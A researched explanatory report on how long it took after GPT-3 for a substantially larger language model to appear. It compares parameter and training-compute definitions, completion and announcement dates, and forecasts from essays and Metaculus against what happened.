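# How long it took for a substantially larger language model to follow GPT-3, and why

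## What was GPT-3, and what counts as a substantially larger model?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. The American company OpenAI made it public on 28 May 2020. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, reported that it had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), ten times as many as any earlier "non-sparse" language model. The "few-shot" in the title refers to giving the model a few examples of a task, such as English sentences with their French translations, after which GPT-3 could often carry on with the task without further training. OpenAI trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million parameters upwards, and the larger ones generally made better use of such examples.

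Language models had been growing quickly for about two years before GPT-3. Brown and colleagues trace the growth from 100 million parameters to 300 million, 1.5 billion, 8 billion, 11 billion and finally 17 billion. Microsoft announced the 17-billion-parameter model, Turing-NLG, in February 2020 as "the largest model ever published", and it held that record for about three months.

The first substantially larger model arrived anywhere from about half a year to well over a year after GPT-3, depending mostly on what one reasonably counts as such a model.

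### Parameters, tokens and training compute

A model's parameters start out as more or less random numbers. Training adjusts them, a little at a time, so that the model's guesses about the next piece of text get closer to the text that actually follows. The designers fix how many parameters there are before training begins, mainly by choosing the number of layers and the width of each layer (the length of the list of numbers that stands for each piece of text inside the model). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, give a simple formula for the standard design:

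parameters ≈ 12 × layers × width²

GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, which gives about 173.9 billion parameters. Most of the other 0.6 billion or so are in the embedding table, which holds one list of numbers for each entry in the model's vocabulary. The total is 174.6 billion, which OpenAI rounded to 175 billion. The parameter count grows with the square of the width, so doubling the width quadruples the count, while doubling the number of layers only doubles it.

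The second quantity is the amount of training text, measured in tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion tokens, counting repeats. It sampled more heavily from the sources it considered better, so training covered Wikipedia 3.4 times but less than half of the filtered web pages that made up most of the training text.

Training compute, the total arithmetic in the final training run, follows from the other two. When the model processes a token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass (making the prediction) costs 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust every parameter, costs about twice as much, or 4. That makes 6 operations per parameter per token:

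training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For GPT-3 this is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3.15 × 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP). Brown and colleagues got 3.14 × 10²³ using the unrounded parameter count. A machine doing a thousand trillion operations per second would need about ten years to do that many.

*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws (2024)* calls this the common approximation, and it works well for GPT-3. It mainly omits part of the computation for attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the ones before it. That part depends on the length of the passage as well as the size of the model. Kaplan and colleagues' formula puts it at about 4.8 billion operations per token in GPT-3's forward pass, against roughly 350 billion for the parameters, so omitting it changes the estimate by between 1 and 2 percent. The estimate also covers only the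 final training run, and the trial runs and failed attempts it excludes add more to a developer's total computation than the omitted part of attention does.

Since compute is a product, a model can have more parameters than another yet take less compute to train. The table shows two invented models, A and B, alongside three real ones, with figures from Brown and colleagues' calculations. RoBERTa-Large is a 2019 model from Facebook, and GPT-3 2.7B is a smaller version of GPT-3.

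| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.15 × 10²³ |
| A (invented) | 400 billion | 100 billion | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| B (invented) | 100 billion | 1,000 billion | 6.0 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 2.7B | 2.65 billion | 300 billion | 4.8 × 10²¹ |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.355 billion | 2,000 billion | 4.3 × 10²¹ |

Model A has more than twice GPT-3's parameters but took about three quarters of its compute to train. Model B has fewer parameters than GPT-3 but took nearly twice the compute. A therefore breaks GPT-3's record if size is measured in parameters, while B does if it is measured in compute. The two real models at the bottom of the table show a less extreme mismatch. One has more than seven times as many parameters as the other, but they took almost the same amount of compute to train.

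### Dense and sparse models

GPT-3 is a dense model, meaning that it uses every parameter to process every token. (Some of its attention layers are called "sparse" because they limit which tokens the model compares with each other, but they still use all their parameters.) A sparse model, or mixture-of-experts model, contains many sub-networks called experts and a small router that selects a few of them for each token. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) showed that such a model can have many parameters while doing little computation per word. One model in the paper had 4,096 experts and used four at a time. It had about 4.3 billion parameters but needed only about 9 million multiply-and-add operations per word, while the best previously published model on the same test had 151 million parameters and needed 151 million operations. The sparse model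 scored slightly better after the same number of passes through the data.

OpenAI limited its claim to "non-sparse" models because of work by Shazeer and colleagues, published in January 2017, that described a sparse model with up to 137 billion parameters. If sparse models are counted, GPT-3 was only about 1.3 times the size of a model published more than three years earlier.

The two kinds of count have since drifted much further apart. Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026), in *MoRE*, describe mixture-of-experts as the dominant design for frontier language models, and list Kimi K2, a Chinese model of 2025, at 1.04 trillion parameters in total with 32 billion active on each token. Is Kimi K2 larger than GPT-3? It has six times as many parameters and uses fewer than a fifth as many at once. (For a sparse model, the parameter count that belongs in the compute formula is the active one.)

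Developers at the time also distinguished dense models from sparse ones. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B (2022)*, which describes a 530-billion-parameter model from Microsoft and Nvidia, claims the size record only among "monolithic" models. It acknowledges that sparse models with more parameters existed, but says it was unclear whether they used each parameter as effectively. Comparing only dense models seems right for the years just after GPT-3 because it compares like with like, although it becomes less useful closer to the present.

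### Measure, threshold and clock

The length of the wait depends on three choices. The first is whether to measure a model's size by its parameters or its training compute. Parameters are the natural choice for this period because developers announced parameter counts, and outsiders can use them to check a claimed record without knowing how much text the model was trained on. Training compute is a closer measure of what a model costs.

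The answer also depends on how much larger a model must be to count as substantially larger. If any increase is enough, Jurassic-1 qualifies. The Israeli company AI21 Labs released it in 2021 with 178 billion parameters, less than 2 percent more than GPT-3. It would be odd to base a forecast on such a small margin. Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) note in *Scaling Language Models* that Jurassic-1 also has a larger vocabulary. A larger vocabulary itself adds parameters, because the embedding table needs an entry for each token. At the other extreme, the threshold could be a tenfold increase, like the one from Turing-NLG to GPT-3, which would require a dense model of 1.75 trillion parameters.

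In this report, a "substantially larger" model is a dense model with at least 1.5 times as many parameters as the one it is compared with, which for GPT-3 means at least 262.5 billion. This threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but it is high enough to exclude differences due to vocabulary or rounding and low enough to include increases that developers treated as new records. Turing-NLG, for example, was only slightly more than 1.5 times the size of the 11-billion-parameter model before it, so requiring a doubling would have excluded it.

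The choice between 1.5 and 2 matters because of one model, Gopher, which Rae and colleagues built at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 1.6 times as many as GPT-3, so it meets a threshold of 1.5 but not 2. Megatron-Turing NLG, at three times GPT-3's size, meets both. Gopher would still fall short of 2 if the threshold were based on compute, because DeepMind trained it on 300 billion tokens, the same number as GPT-3, which makes its compute 1.6 times GPT-3's as well.

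Gopher also shows why the choice of date matters. Rae and colleagues date the model to December 2020, but DeepMind (2021) announced it only on 8 December 2021. The completion date is more useful for forecasting how fast a rival can catch up, because it is a better guide to what developers were able to build. The announcement date is a better guide to what people outside the company could have known, so a bet settled from public information has to use it. For many models, it is also the only date available.

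Both measures of the wait start on 28 May 2020, when OpenAI's competitors could first read about GPT-3. OpenAI must have finished training the model earlier, so the time from GPT-3's announcement to a rival's completion date is somewhat shorter than the time between the completion of the two models.

### Why a forecaster would want the number

Suppose a builder promises to fit a new kitchen in six weeks. The customer could judge from the plans whether that is realistic, or could ask the neighbours and learn that seven of the last ten kitchens this firm fitted took longer than eight weeks. Those ten kitchens are a reference class, the set of past cases chosen as comparable. Seven in ten is a base rate, which is how often, or how soon, something has happened in such cases. The base rate is a good starting point even for a customer who knows a lot about kitchens, because it includes the late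 deliveries and burst pipes that nobody puts in a plan. Its weakness is that it depends on which cases are chosen. Ten kitchens by this firm and a thousand home renovations across the city may give quite different rates, and it is not always obvious which set the new kitchen belongs to.

Record-breaking language models can form a reference class too. A forecaster can measure how long it took after each one for a model 1.5 times the size to appear, and use those waits to make a first guess about the current record holder. The wait after GPT-3 is particularly interesting because GPT-3 was such a large jump in size, but that is also a reason to doubt that the other waits are comparable.

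The time it took for a substantially larger model to follow GPT-3 is a rough measure of how long competitors need to match a company that builds a model far larger than any other. It is also a rough measure of how long customers, rivals and governments have to respond while only one company has such a model. Both measures are rough because a rival may choose not to build a larger model, or may build one and not announce it.

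What counts as substantially larger also affects estimates of how fast models grow, and differences in the assumed rate compound. If the largest model grew tenfold every year, its size would multiply by a thousand in three years. At 1.6 times a year, the ratio of Gopher's size to GPT-3's, it would multiply by about four.

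## When did a larger model appear?

DeepMind finished training Gopher, the first substantially larger model known to have followed GPT-3, in December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3. But DeepMind did not announce Gopher for another year. Microsoft and Nvidia were the first to announce such a model, the much larger Megatron-Turing NLG, in October 2021, more than sixteen months after GPT-3. Other definitions give waits from one month to nearly three years.

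The table lists twelve models that could be said to have passed GPT-3. The months run from 28 May 2020 to each model's announcement. Nearly all the compute figures use the usual approximation of six operations per parameter per token, so they are comparable. OpenAI has never published GPT-4's size or compute, so its figure is an estimate by Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. The announcement dates for Megatron-Turing NLG and PaLM also come from Epoch AI. The table gives only total parameters for the three sparse models. Other dashes mark figures that the developer has not published or that nobody can estimate reliably.

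| Model | Developer | Parameters (billion) | Tokens (billion) | Training compute (10²³ FLOP) | Training finished | Announced | Months after GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 | 300 | 3.1 | — | 28 May 2020 | 0 |
| GShard (sparse) | Google | 600 | — | — | — | 30 June 2020 | 1.1 |
| Switch Transformer (sparse) | Google | 1,571 | — | — | — | 11 January 2021 | 7.5 |
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners | 207 | 40 to 409 | 0.5 to 5.1 | — | April 2021 | 11 |
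| HyperCLOVA | NAVER | 204 | — | 0.5 to 6.9 | — | 25 May 2021 | 11.9 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 | 300 | 3.2 | — | 11 August 2021 | 14.5 |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur | 245 | 180 | 2.6 | — | by October 2021 | 16 |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 | 270 | 8.6 | March to October 2021 | 11 October 2021 | 16.4 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 | 300 | 5.0 | December 2020 | 8 December 2021 | 18.3 |
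| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory | 260 | — | — | — | December 2021 | 18 to 19 |
| GLaM (sparse) | Google | 1,200 | — | — | — | December 2021 | 18 to 19 |
| PaLM | Google | 540 | 780 | 25 | — | 4 April 2022 | 22.2 |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | — | — | 210 (estimate) | August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 33.5 |

For each definition of "larger", the table gives a model from this list. The last column gives the first model known to have finished training, where there is enough evidence to tell when it finished.

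| Definition | First announced | First known to finish training |
|---|---|---|
| Any increase in parameters, dense | PanGu-α, 11 months | Gopher, about 7 months |
| 1.5 times the parameters, dense | Megatron-Turing NLG, 16.4 months | Gopher, about 7 months |
| 2 times the parameters, dense | Megatron-Turing NLG, 16.4 months | Megatron-Turing NLG, 9 to 16 months |
| 1.5 times the parameters, sparse models included | GShard, 1.1 months | — |
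| 1.5 times the compute | Megatron-Turing NLG, 16.4 months (probably) | Gopher, about 7 months |
| 2 times the compute | Megatron-Turing NLG, 16.4 months | Megatron-Turing NLG, 9 to 16 months |
| 5 times the compute | PaLM, 22.2 months | — |
| 10 times the compute | GPT-4, 33.5 months | GPT-4, 26 to 27 months |

### Counting parameters

The first dense model announced with more parameters than GPT-3 was PanGu-α, a Chinese-language model from Huawei and several partners. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) gives the model's size as 207 billion parameters. This is consistent with its 64 layers and width of 16,384, for which the formula 12 × layers × width² gives 206 billion before adding the embedding table. A month later, the Korean internet company NAVER unveiled HyperCLOVA, with 204 billion parameters. NAVER called this "much more" than GPT-3's 175 billion, although it is only 17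 percent more.

The largest PanGu-α model may not have been finished when its developers announced it. Zeng and colleagues wrote that the training loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, was still falling when training ended, and they called their models "still under-trained". They reported few-shot test scores only for the smaller versions, with 2.6 billion and 13 billion parameters. Months later, *What Changes Can Large-scale Language Models Bring?*, the HyperCLOVA paper by Kim, Kim and colleagues (2021), still referred to the 207-billion-parameter version as "on-going work".

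Leaving out PanGu-α lengthens the wait by only a month, until HyperCLOVA. But HyperCLOVA has a similar weakness. The largest model that Kim and colleagues describe has 82 billion parameters, and NAVER's announcement gives almost no technical detail about the 204-billion-parameter one. If both are left out, the first larger model is Jurassic-1, which came in August 2021, 14.5 months after GPT-3, and was less than 2 percent larger.

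For larger increases, the exact threshold hardly affects the announcement wait. Yuan 1.0, a Chinese model from the server maker Inspur, has 1.4 times as many parameters as GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing NLG has three times as many. Their announcements came within about two weeks of each other, so any threshold between 1.2 and 3 gives a wait of about sixteen months. ERNIE 3.0 Titan, with 260 billion parameters, falls about 1 percent short of the 1.5 threshold, but this doesn't affect the wait because Baidu announced it later, in December 2021.

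The threshold matters much more for completion dates. Rae and colleagues trained Gopher for 920 hours, or a little over 38 days, in November and December 2020. Even a run that started on 1 November could not have ended before 9 December, so Gopher finished training between 6.4 and 7.1 months after GPT-3.

Gopher is less than twice the size of GPT-3, so the next candidate for a doubling is Megatron-Turing NLG. Microsoft and Nvidia did not say when they finished training it, but the details they published narrow down the date. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* lists a web snapshot from January 2021 among the training data. Each training step covered about 3.9 million tokens and took 44 to 60 seconds, depending on how many servers were in use, so training on 270 billion tokens would take five to seven weeks. The companies could hardly have finished before March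 2021, nine months after GPT-3, and had presumably finished by the time they announced the model in October.

By January 2021, DeepMind had already finished a dense model larger than GPT-3, but a well-informed outsider at the time would have said that none existed.

It is unlikely that an earlier announcement escaped notice. In *Tracking large-scale AI models*, Rahman, Owen and You (2024) looked for every model that took more than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's compute. They checked benchmark results, model repositories and the posts of major laboratories, and ran news searches in English and fifteen other languages. They counted only two such models published in 2020, apparently GPT-3 and Google's chatbot Meena, which came before it. Gopher would have been the third, and the largest, if DeepMind had published it that year. But as Rahman and colleagues acknowledge, no search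 can find a model that its developer keeps secret, so an even earlier successor to GPT-3 may yet come to light.

If sparse models count, a larger model appeared about a month after GPT-3. Google published GShard, a translation model with 600 billion parameters, on 30 June 2020. Google's Switch Transformer followed in January 2021 with about nine times as many parameters as GPT-3. Total parameter count is a poor guide to how much computation a sparse model does. GLaM, for example, has 1.2 trillion parameters but uses about 97 billion at a time, just over half as many as GPT-3 uses.

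### Counting training compute

It is easy to make mistakes when comparing compute, because developers do not all count the same operations. Rae and colleagues put Gopher's training at 6.31 × 10²³ FLOP. That is 2.0 times GPT-3's 3.14 × 10²³, which would make Gopher just large enough to count as a doubling.

The two figures are not comparable, however. Gopher was too large for the memory of the chips that DeepMind was using, and one way to save memory is to discard many of the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again when the backward pass needs them. This amounts to running the forward pass twice. The cost per parameter per token rises from 6 operations (2 forward and 4 backward) to 8, or a third more, and Rae and colleagues included that extra third in their total. The repeated work helps the model fit on the chips but does not give it any additional training. Removing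 it leaves about 4.7 × 10²³ FLOP, while the usual approximation gives:

6 × 280 billion × 300 billion ≈ 5.0 × 10²³

Gopher's compute was therefore 1.5 to 1.6 times GPT-3's, depending on which of these figures one uses.

With the same correction, Yuan 1.0 used less training compute than GPT-3. Inspur reported 4,095 petaflop/s-days (each is a thousand trillion operations per second for a day), or 3.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is somewhat more than GPT-3's total. But 245 billion parameters and 180 billion tokens give that figure only at 8 operations per parameter per token, which suggests that Inspur also counted recomputation. At 6 operations, the total is about 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP. This is less than GPT-3's because Yuan 1.0 has 40 percent more parameters but was trained on 40 percent fewer tokens.

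It is unclear how many tokens PanGu-α was trained on. Readings of the training curve that Zeng and colleagues published put the number at about 40 billion for the largest version. Their training settings list 130,000 steps of 2,048 passages each, then another 130,000 steps of 1,024 passages each, with 1,024 tokens per passage, which comes to 409 billion tokens. Multiplying the size of each source of text by the number of times training covered it gives about 318 billion.

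The difference between the two token counts is large enough to change the answer. Training PanGu-α on 40 billion tokens would have taken about 5 × 10²² FLOP, a sixth of GPT-3's compute, while 409 billion would have taken about 5.1 × 10²³, slightly more than Gopher. With the higher count, a publicly known model with 1.5 times GPT-3's compute appeared only eleven months after GPT-3. Both counts could be right if the settings describe the planned run and the curve shows how far it had got by April 2021. That would fit with Kim and colleagues' remark that the work was still going on, and with the missing test scores. But this is a guess, and the lower figure is too uncertain to repeat without a warning.

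Estimates for HyperCLOVA vary just as widely. One public list of large models puts its compute at 5.4 × 10²² FLOP, without a source. NAVER's announcement mentions a collection of 560 billion tokens but not how much of it NAVER used to train the 204-billion-parameter model. If NAVER trained the model on the whole collection once, the approximation gives 6.9 × 10²³ FLOP, almost thirteen times the lower estimate.

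Either figure is possible given NAVER's hardware. Kim and colleagues trained their 82-billion-parameter model on 150 billion tokens in 13.4 days, using 1,024 Nvidia A100 chips. At the same speed, training the larger model would have taken about ten days under the lower estimate and about four months under the higher one. NAVER had been running its new supercomputer since October 2020, so it had time for either before announcing HyperCLOVA in May 2021.

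The smaller model is probably the best guide to how much data NAVER used for the 204-billion-parameter model. Kim and colleagues used versions of the smaller model that had seen 150 billion and 300 billion tokens. If NAVER trained the larger model on similar amounts, its compute was between 1.8 × 10²³ and 3.7 × 10²³ FLOP, or 0.6 to 1.2 times GPT-3's. It would have needed about 385 billion tokens to reach 1.5 times GPT-3's compute, so HyperCLOVA seems more likely than not to have fallen short of that threshold.

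If PanGu-α also fell short, Megatron-Turing NLG was the first announced model with at least 1.5 times GPT-3's compute. It had about three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but was trained on slightly fewer tokens, so its compute was 2.7 times GPT-3's. It would also pass a threshold of 2 times. PanGu-α would not, and HyperCLOVA would only if its highest estimate, 2.2 times GPT-3's compute, is right. That estimate requires the model to have seen nearly all of NAVER's text.

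The next big increase in compute came mostly from training on more text. Google announced PaLM in April 2022 with 540 billion parameters, only 2 percent more than Megatron-Turing NLG, but trained it on 780 billion tokens, nearly three times as many. Epoch AI puts PaLM's training compute at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 8 times GPT-3's and nearly three times the previous record.

The first model trained with more than ten times GPT-3's compute was GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, about 67 times as much as GPT-3, and its *Data on AI Models* lists GPT-4 as the first model above 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders cannot check this estimate against a published parameter or token count, but it would have to be nearly seven times too high for GPT-4 to miss the tenfold threshold. It is therefore safer to base a forecast on the threshold than on the estimate.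 The length of the wait depends more on which date is used. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, so the wait for a tenfold increase was 26 to 27 months by completion date and 33.5 months by announcement date.

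## Was the wait longer than earlier records and forecasts suggested?

In the two years before GPT-3, a language model at least twice the size of the previous record holder appeared every 4.7 months on average. Megatron-Turing NLG, the first announced model at least twice the size of GPT-3, took more than three times as long to appear. Most people who forecast model sizes in the year after GPT-3 also expected much faster growth. The delay looks smaller after allowing for GPT-3's large jump over earlier models, though a forecaster who did so in May 2020, using the growth rate up to then, would still have expected a model twice the size in eight or nine months.

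### The waits before GPT-3

The table follows the record for dense language models from OpenAI's first GPT to GPT-3.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters | Size relative to previous model | Months since previous model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | OpenAI | June 2018 | 117 million | — | — |
| BERT-Large | Google | October 2018 | 340 million | 2.9 times | 4.0 |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 4.4 times | 4.1 |
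| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion | 5.5 times | 5.9 |
| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17.2 billion | 2.1 times | 5.9 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 10.2 times | 3.5 |

In *GTC21 Jensen Huang keynote*, Huang (2021), the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, charted the same models from BERT-Large onwards, plus Google's T5, which had 11 billion parameters. The table omits T5 because it was only 1.3 times the size of Megatron-LM. Every model in the table was at least twice the size of the one before, so thresholds of 1.5 and 2 give the same list.

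The five waits add up to about 23.5 months, an average of 4.7. The simplest way to turn that average into a forecast is to assume a constant rate, meaning that a successor is equally likely to appear in any month, however long everyone has already waited. Then:

chance of arrival within t months = 1 − exp(−t / 4.7)

An exponential model with a mean wait of 4.7 months gives a 72 percent chance of a successor within six months and 92 percent within a year. Microsoft and Nvidia announced Megatron-Turing NLG after 16.4 months, and the model gives a chance of exp(−16.4 / 4.7), or about 3 percent, of a wait longer than that.

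That figure is too confident, because five waits are not enough to establish the true average. If the constant-rate assumption is right, a 90 percent confidence interval for the average wait runs from 2.6 to 11.9 months. A standard correction for this uncertainty replaces the exponential formula with:

chance of waiting longer than t months = (23.5 / (23.5 + t))⁵

With t = 16.4, the chance is 7 percent. The choice of models affects the result about as much. One could reasonably leave out BERT, because it fills in missing words instead of continuing a text. Leaving it out raises the average wait to 5.9 months, and the simple formula then gives a 6 percent chance of a wait as long as the actual one.

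However, all five earlier waits were between 3.5 and 5.9 months, whereas a constant rate would usually produce some very short waits and some very long ones. If this regularity was real, the constant-rate model overstates the chance of a long wait, and the wait after GPT-3, which was nearly three times as long as the longest of the five, was even less likely than the 3 percent estimate.

The wait looks ordinary if it ends when DeepMind finished training Gopher, about seven months after GPT-3. The simple formula gives a 23 percent chance of a wait at least that long. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the earlier waits run from one announcement to the next and this one ends when training finished. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent delay came from DeepMind not announcing Gopher sooner.

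### Allowing for the size of the jump

The constant-rate model gives the same forecast after Turing-NLG, which barely doubled the record size, as after GPT-3, which increased it tenfold. But rivals have more catching up to do after a larger jump.

The earlier records show some sign that bigger jumps were followed by longer waits. Among the four earlier models with a successor in the table, Turing-NLG was the smallest jump, and its successor came soonest, after 3.5 months. BERT-Large was the next smallest, and GPT-2 followed it after 4.1 months. GPT-2 and Megatron-LM were bigger jumps, and the wait after each was 5.9 months. A straight line fitted to these four points predicts a wait of about ten months after a tenfold jump. Using the logarithm of the jump instead gives about eight months. Both predictions rest on only four points, and a tenfold jump lies far outside their range.

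A forecaster could also have extended the growth trend from before GPT-3. The record grew 147-fold in the 20 months from GPT-1 (June 2018) to Turing-NLG (February 2020), or about twentyfold a year. At that rate, the record would have reached GPT-3's size in November 2020 and twice that size in February 2021. By this trend, GPT-3 came about six months early, and a model twice as large was due eight or nine months after it.

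Both methods use only information that was publicly available in May 2020. Each gives a forecast about twice as long as the simple average, and the actual wait was about twice as long as those forecasts.

It looks normal only with a slower growth rate, which nobody could have calculated until later. Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap*, fitted a trend to 129 notable models from 2018 to 2022 and found growth of 0.9 orders of magnitude a year, or about eightfold. Starting from Turing-NLG's 17 billion parameters, the time to reach twice GPT-3's size would be:

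12 × log₁₀(350 / 17) / 0.9 ≈ 17.5 months

Megatron-Turing NLG had 530 billion parameters, about three times as many as GPT-3, and came 20 months after Turing-NLG. The trend takes 19.9 months to reach that size from Turing-NLG, so the model arrived almost exactly on schedule. GPT-3 was ahead of the trend, which would not have reached 175 billion parameters until March 2021, ten months after OpenAI announced GPT-3.

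This trend is weaker evidence than it looks. Villalobos and colleagues included GPT-3, Megatron-Turing NLG and later models in their data, so the trend partly reflects the models it is being used to assess. The data also cover vision and game-playing systems, and publication date explains little of the variation in size (R² = 0.31, where 1 would be a perfect fit). Starting the trend line at Turing-NLG, then the largest of its kind, also assumes that record sizes grow at the same rate as the sizes of notable models in general.

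The trend also disappears among the largest models. Few models had between 20 billion and 70 billion parameters, so Villalobos and colleagues fitted separate trends on either side of that gap. The 102 smaller models grew by 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, while the 27 larger ones did not grow on average, and their trend had an R² of 0.00. The language models among the larger ones seemed to shrink slightly, but the trend is flat without GShard and Switch Transformer, two early sparse models. Villalobos and colleagues warn that splitting so few models into groups risks mistaking noise for a pattern. Still, the single trend soon overestimated the size of the largest models. It would have reached about 1.45 trillion parameters by April 2022, six months after Megatron-Turing NLG, but PaLM, announced that month, had 540 billion.

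Training compute is another way to estimate how early GPT-3 was. The average trend among notable models did not reach GPT-3's compute until about June 2022, so by that measure GPT-3 was two years early. But record models normally use far more compute than the average. Language models with about ten times the trend's compute were common, and by that standard GPT-3 was due in late July 2020, which makes it only two months early. A researcher who had trained large language models at an AI safety laboratory said that GPT-3 probably pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year sooner than they would otherwise have gone. Weighting these three estimates at 30, 50 and 20 percent respectively puts GPT-3 about 11 months early, with a 90 percent interval of 5 to 17 months.

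If GPT-3 arrived 11 months early, that would explain nearly all of the wait. GPT-3 would have been due in late April 2021 and its successor, after the usual 4.7 months, in mid-September. Megatron-Turing NLG arrived on 11 October. But the 11-month figure is a compromise between estimates of about 25, 2 and 12 months, and the first two rely on the same data, so the interval probably understates the uncertainty. If GPT-3 was only two months early, its successor was due before the end of 2020.

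### What forecasters expected

*Are we in an AI overhang?* (Jones, July 2020) predicted that GPT-3 would trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". An overhang is a period when people could already build a far more powerful system but have not realised that they can. Jones put GPT-3's cost at about $5 million for computing and perhaps $10 million for labour. The largest technology companies were each spending tens of billions of dollars a year on research and equipment, so a billion-dollar model seemed affordable. Jones also considered obstacles, including the supply of chips and the difficulty of connecting hundreds of thousands of them, and thought some might take more than months to overcome.

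One reader of the essay would not have been surprised to see a trillion-parameter model from Google by the end of 2020. Google's Switch Transformer passed that size eleven days into 2021, but it was sparse.

About nine months after the essay, another reader pointed out that nobody had announced a project using anything close to 100 times GPT-3's compute. Jones agreed, called the essay "pretty 'shrill'" and regretted not making more concrete predictions. Jones attributed the mistake to treating a strong personal reaction to GPT-3 as typical, when it was unusual even among people already worried about AI. Jones revised the forecast to a substantial chance of something ten times larger within 18 months, with a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely.

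Jones did not say when the 18 months began. If they began with the essay, they ended in January 2022, when the largest announced model had 2.7 times GPT-3's compute. If they began with the revision, they ended in about October 2022, by which time Google had announced PaLM, with 8 times GPT-3's compute. No model with ten times the compute had been announced by either date, although OpenAI had secretly trained GPT-4 by the second. This counts only mildly against the revised forecast, since "a substantial chance" could mean 30 percent. The forecast's other half, about the hundredfold increase, was right.

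Like Jones, Benaich and Hogarth (2020) expected a huge increase. In *State of AI Report 2020*, an annual survey of the field, they predicted in October 2020 that the first 10-trillion-parameter model would appear. They grade such predictions after a year, and they counted this one as correct. According to State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), which lists all their past grades, they did so because Microsoft had demonstrated the training of models with up to 32 trillion parameters.

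That grade is generous. Microsoft had shown that its software could handle a model of that size, which is much easier than training one to the point of being useful. In the original scorecard, the State of AI Report (2021) described the prediction as being about a dense model and said it was unclear whether such models could learn better than existing ones. Megatron-Turing NLG, the largest dense model known to have been fully trained by October 2021, was about a twentieth of the predicted size.

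In April 2021, Huang, whose company sells chips for training large models, showed a slide that forecast models with 100 trillion parameters by 2023. Reaching that size would have required growth of roughly 0.9 orders of magnitude a year from GPT-3, about the rate that Villalobos and colleagues later found. But Huang's line started at GPT-3, as if the tenfold jump to GPT-3 had been an ordinary step. In 2023, the largest dense models with published sizes had a little over half a trillion parameters, so the forecast was nearly 200 times too high.

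Huang's slide did not include the word "dense", however, and the forecast looks much better without that restriction. In February 2020, Barnett (2020) asked on the forecasting site Metaculus whether anyone would train a model with 100 trillion parameters before 2026. The question resolved as "yes" in March 2022, almost four years before the deadline. A stricter version, *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), opened on Metaculus in January 2023, and forecasters in 2025 still thought the answer was probably no.

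A third Metaculus question, *How many parameters will GPT-4 have (if it is released), in billions* (2020), was open from July 2020 to July 2021. The median answer of 110 forecasters was 3.6 trillion parameters, about 20 times GPT-3's size, and their middle 50 percent range ran from 1.4 trillion to 8.9 trillion. They put only about a 2 percent chance on GPT-4 being smaller than GPT-3. The question set no date for GPT-4, so the forecasts are better evidence of the expected size of the next jump than of the expected wait. It resolved as ambiguous because OpenAI never published the number of parameters.

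Metaculus forecasters also expected a model of roughly GPT-3's size to become freely available sooner than it did. In *When will a language model with at least 100B parameters be open*, isinlor (2020) asked when somebody would open-source a language model with at least 100 billion parameters and permit commercial use. The forecast was 8 December 2021, and the actual date was 23 June 2022. Counting from the end of July 2020, when the question opened, the wait was 40 percent longer than forecast. This wait differs from the wait for a larger model, because a developer that can build an open model of this size may still prefer not to release it.

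The most accurate forecast of dense model size came a year later than most of these. *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, August 2021) described an imagined 2023 in which the biggest models had about half a trillion parameters. Some readers thought this too low, since it was only three times GPT-3's size. Kokotajlo expected the growth of dense models to slow considerably, and it did. Megatron-Turing NLG reached half a trillion two months after the essay, much sooner than 2023, but published sizes then stayed near that level. GPT-4 may have been an exception.

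### Had growth slowed by October 2021?

The announcement of Megatron-Turing NLG started an argument about whether model growth had slowed. In *NVIDIA and Microsoft releases 530B parameter transformer*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, one commenter saw "a noticeable slowdown" compared with the trend in earlier models.

Another commenter replied that GPT-3 made the chart misleading because it was the largest and fastest increase, and that the earlier models fitted the trend well without it. This commenter also thought the pandemic had probably slowed development for a while. The first side answered that a line through only the models before GPT-3 was still noticeably steeper, and that Megatron-Turing NLG was further below that line than any earlier model.

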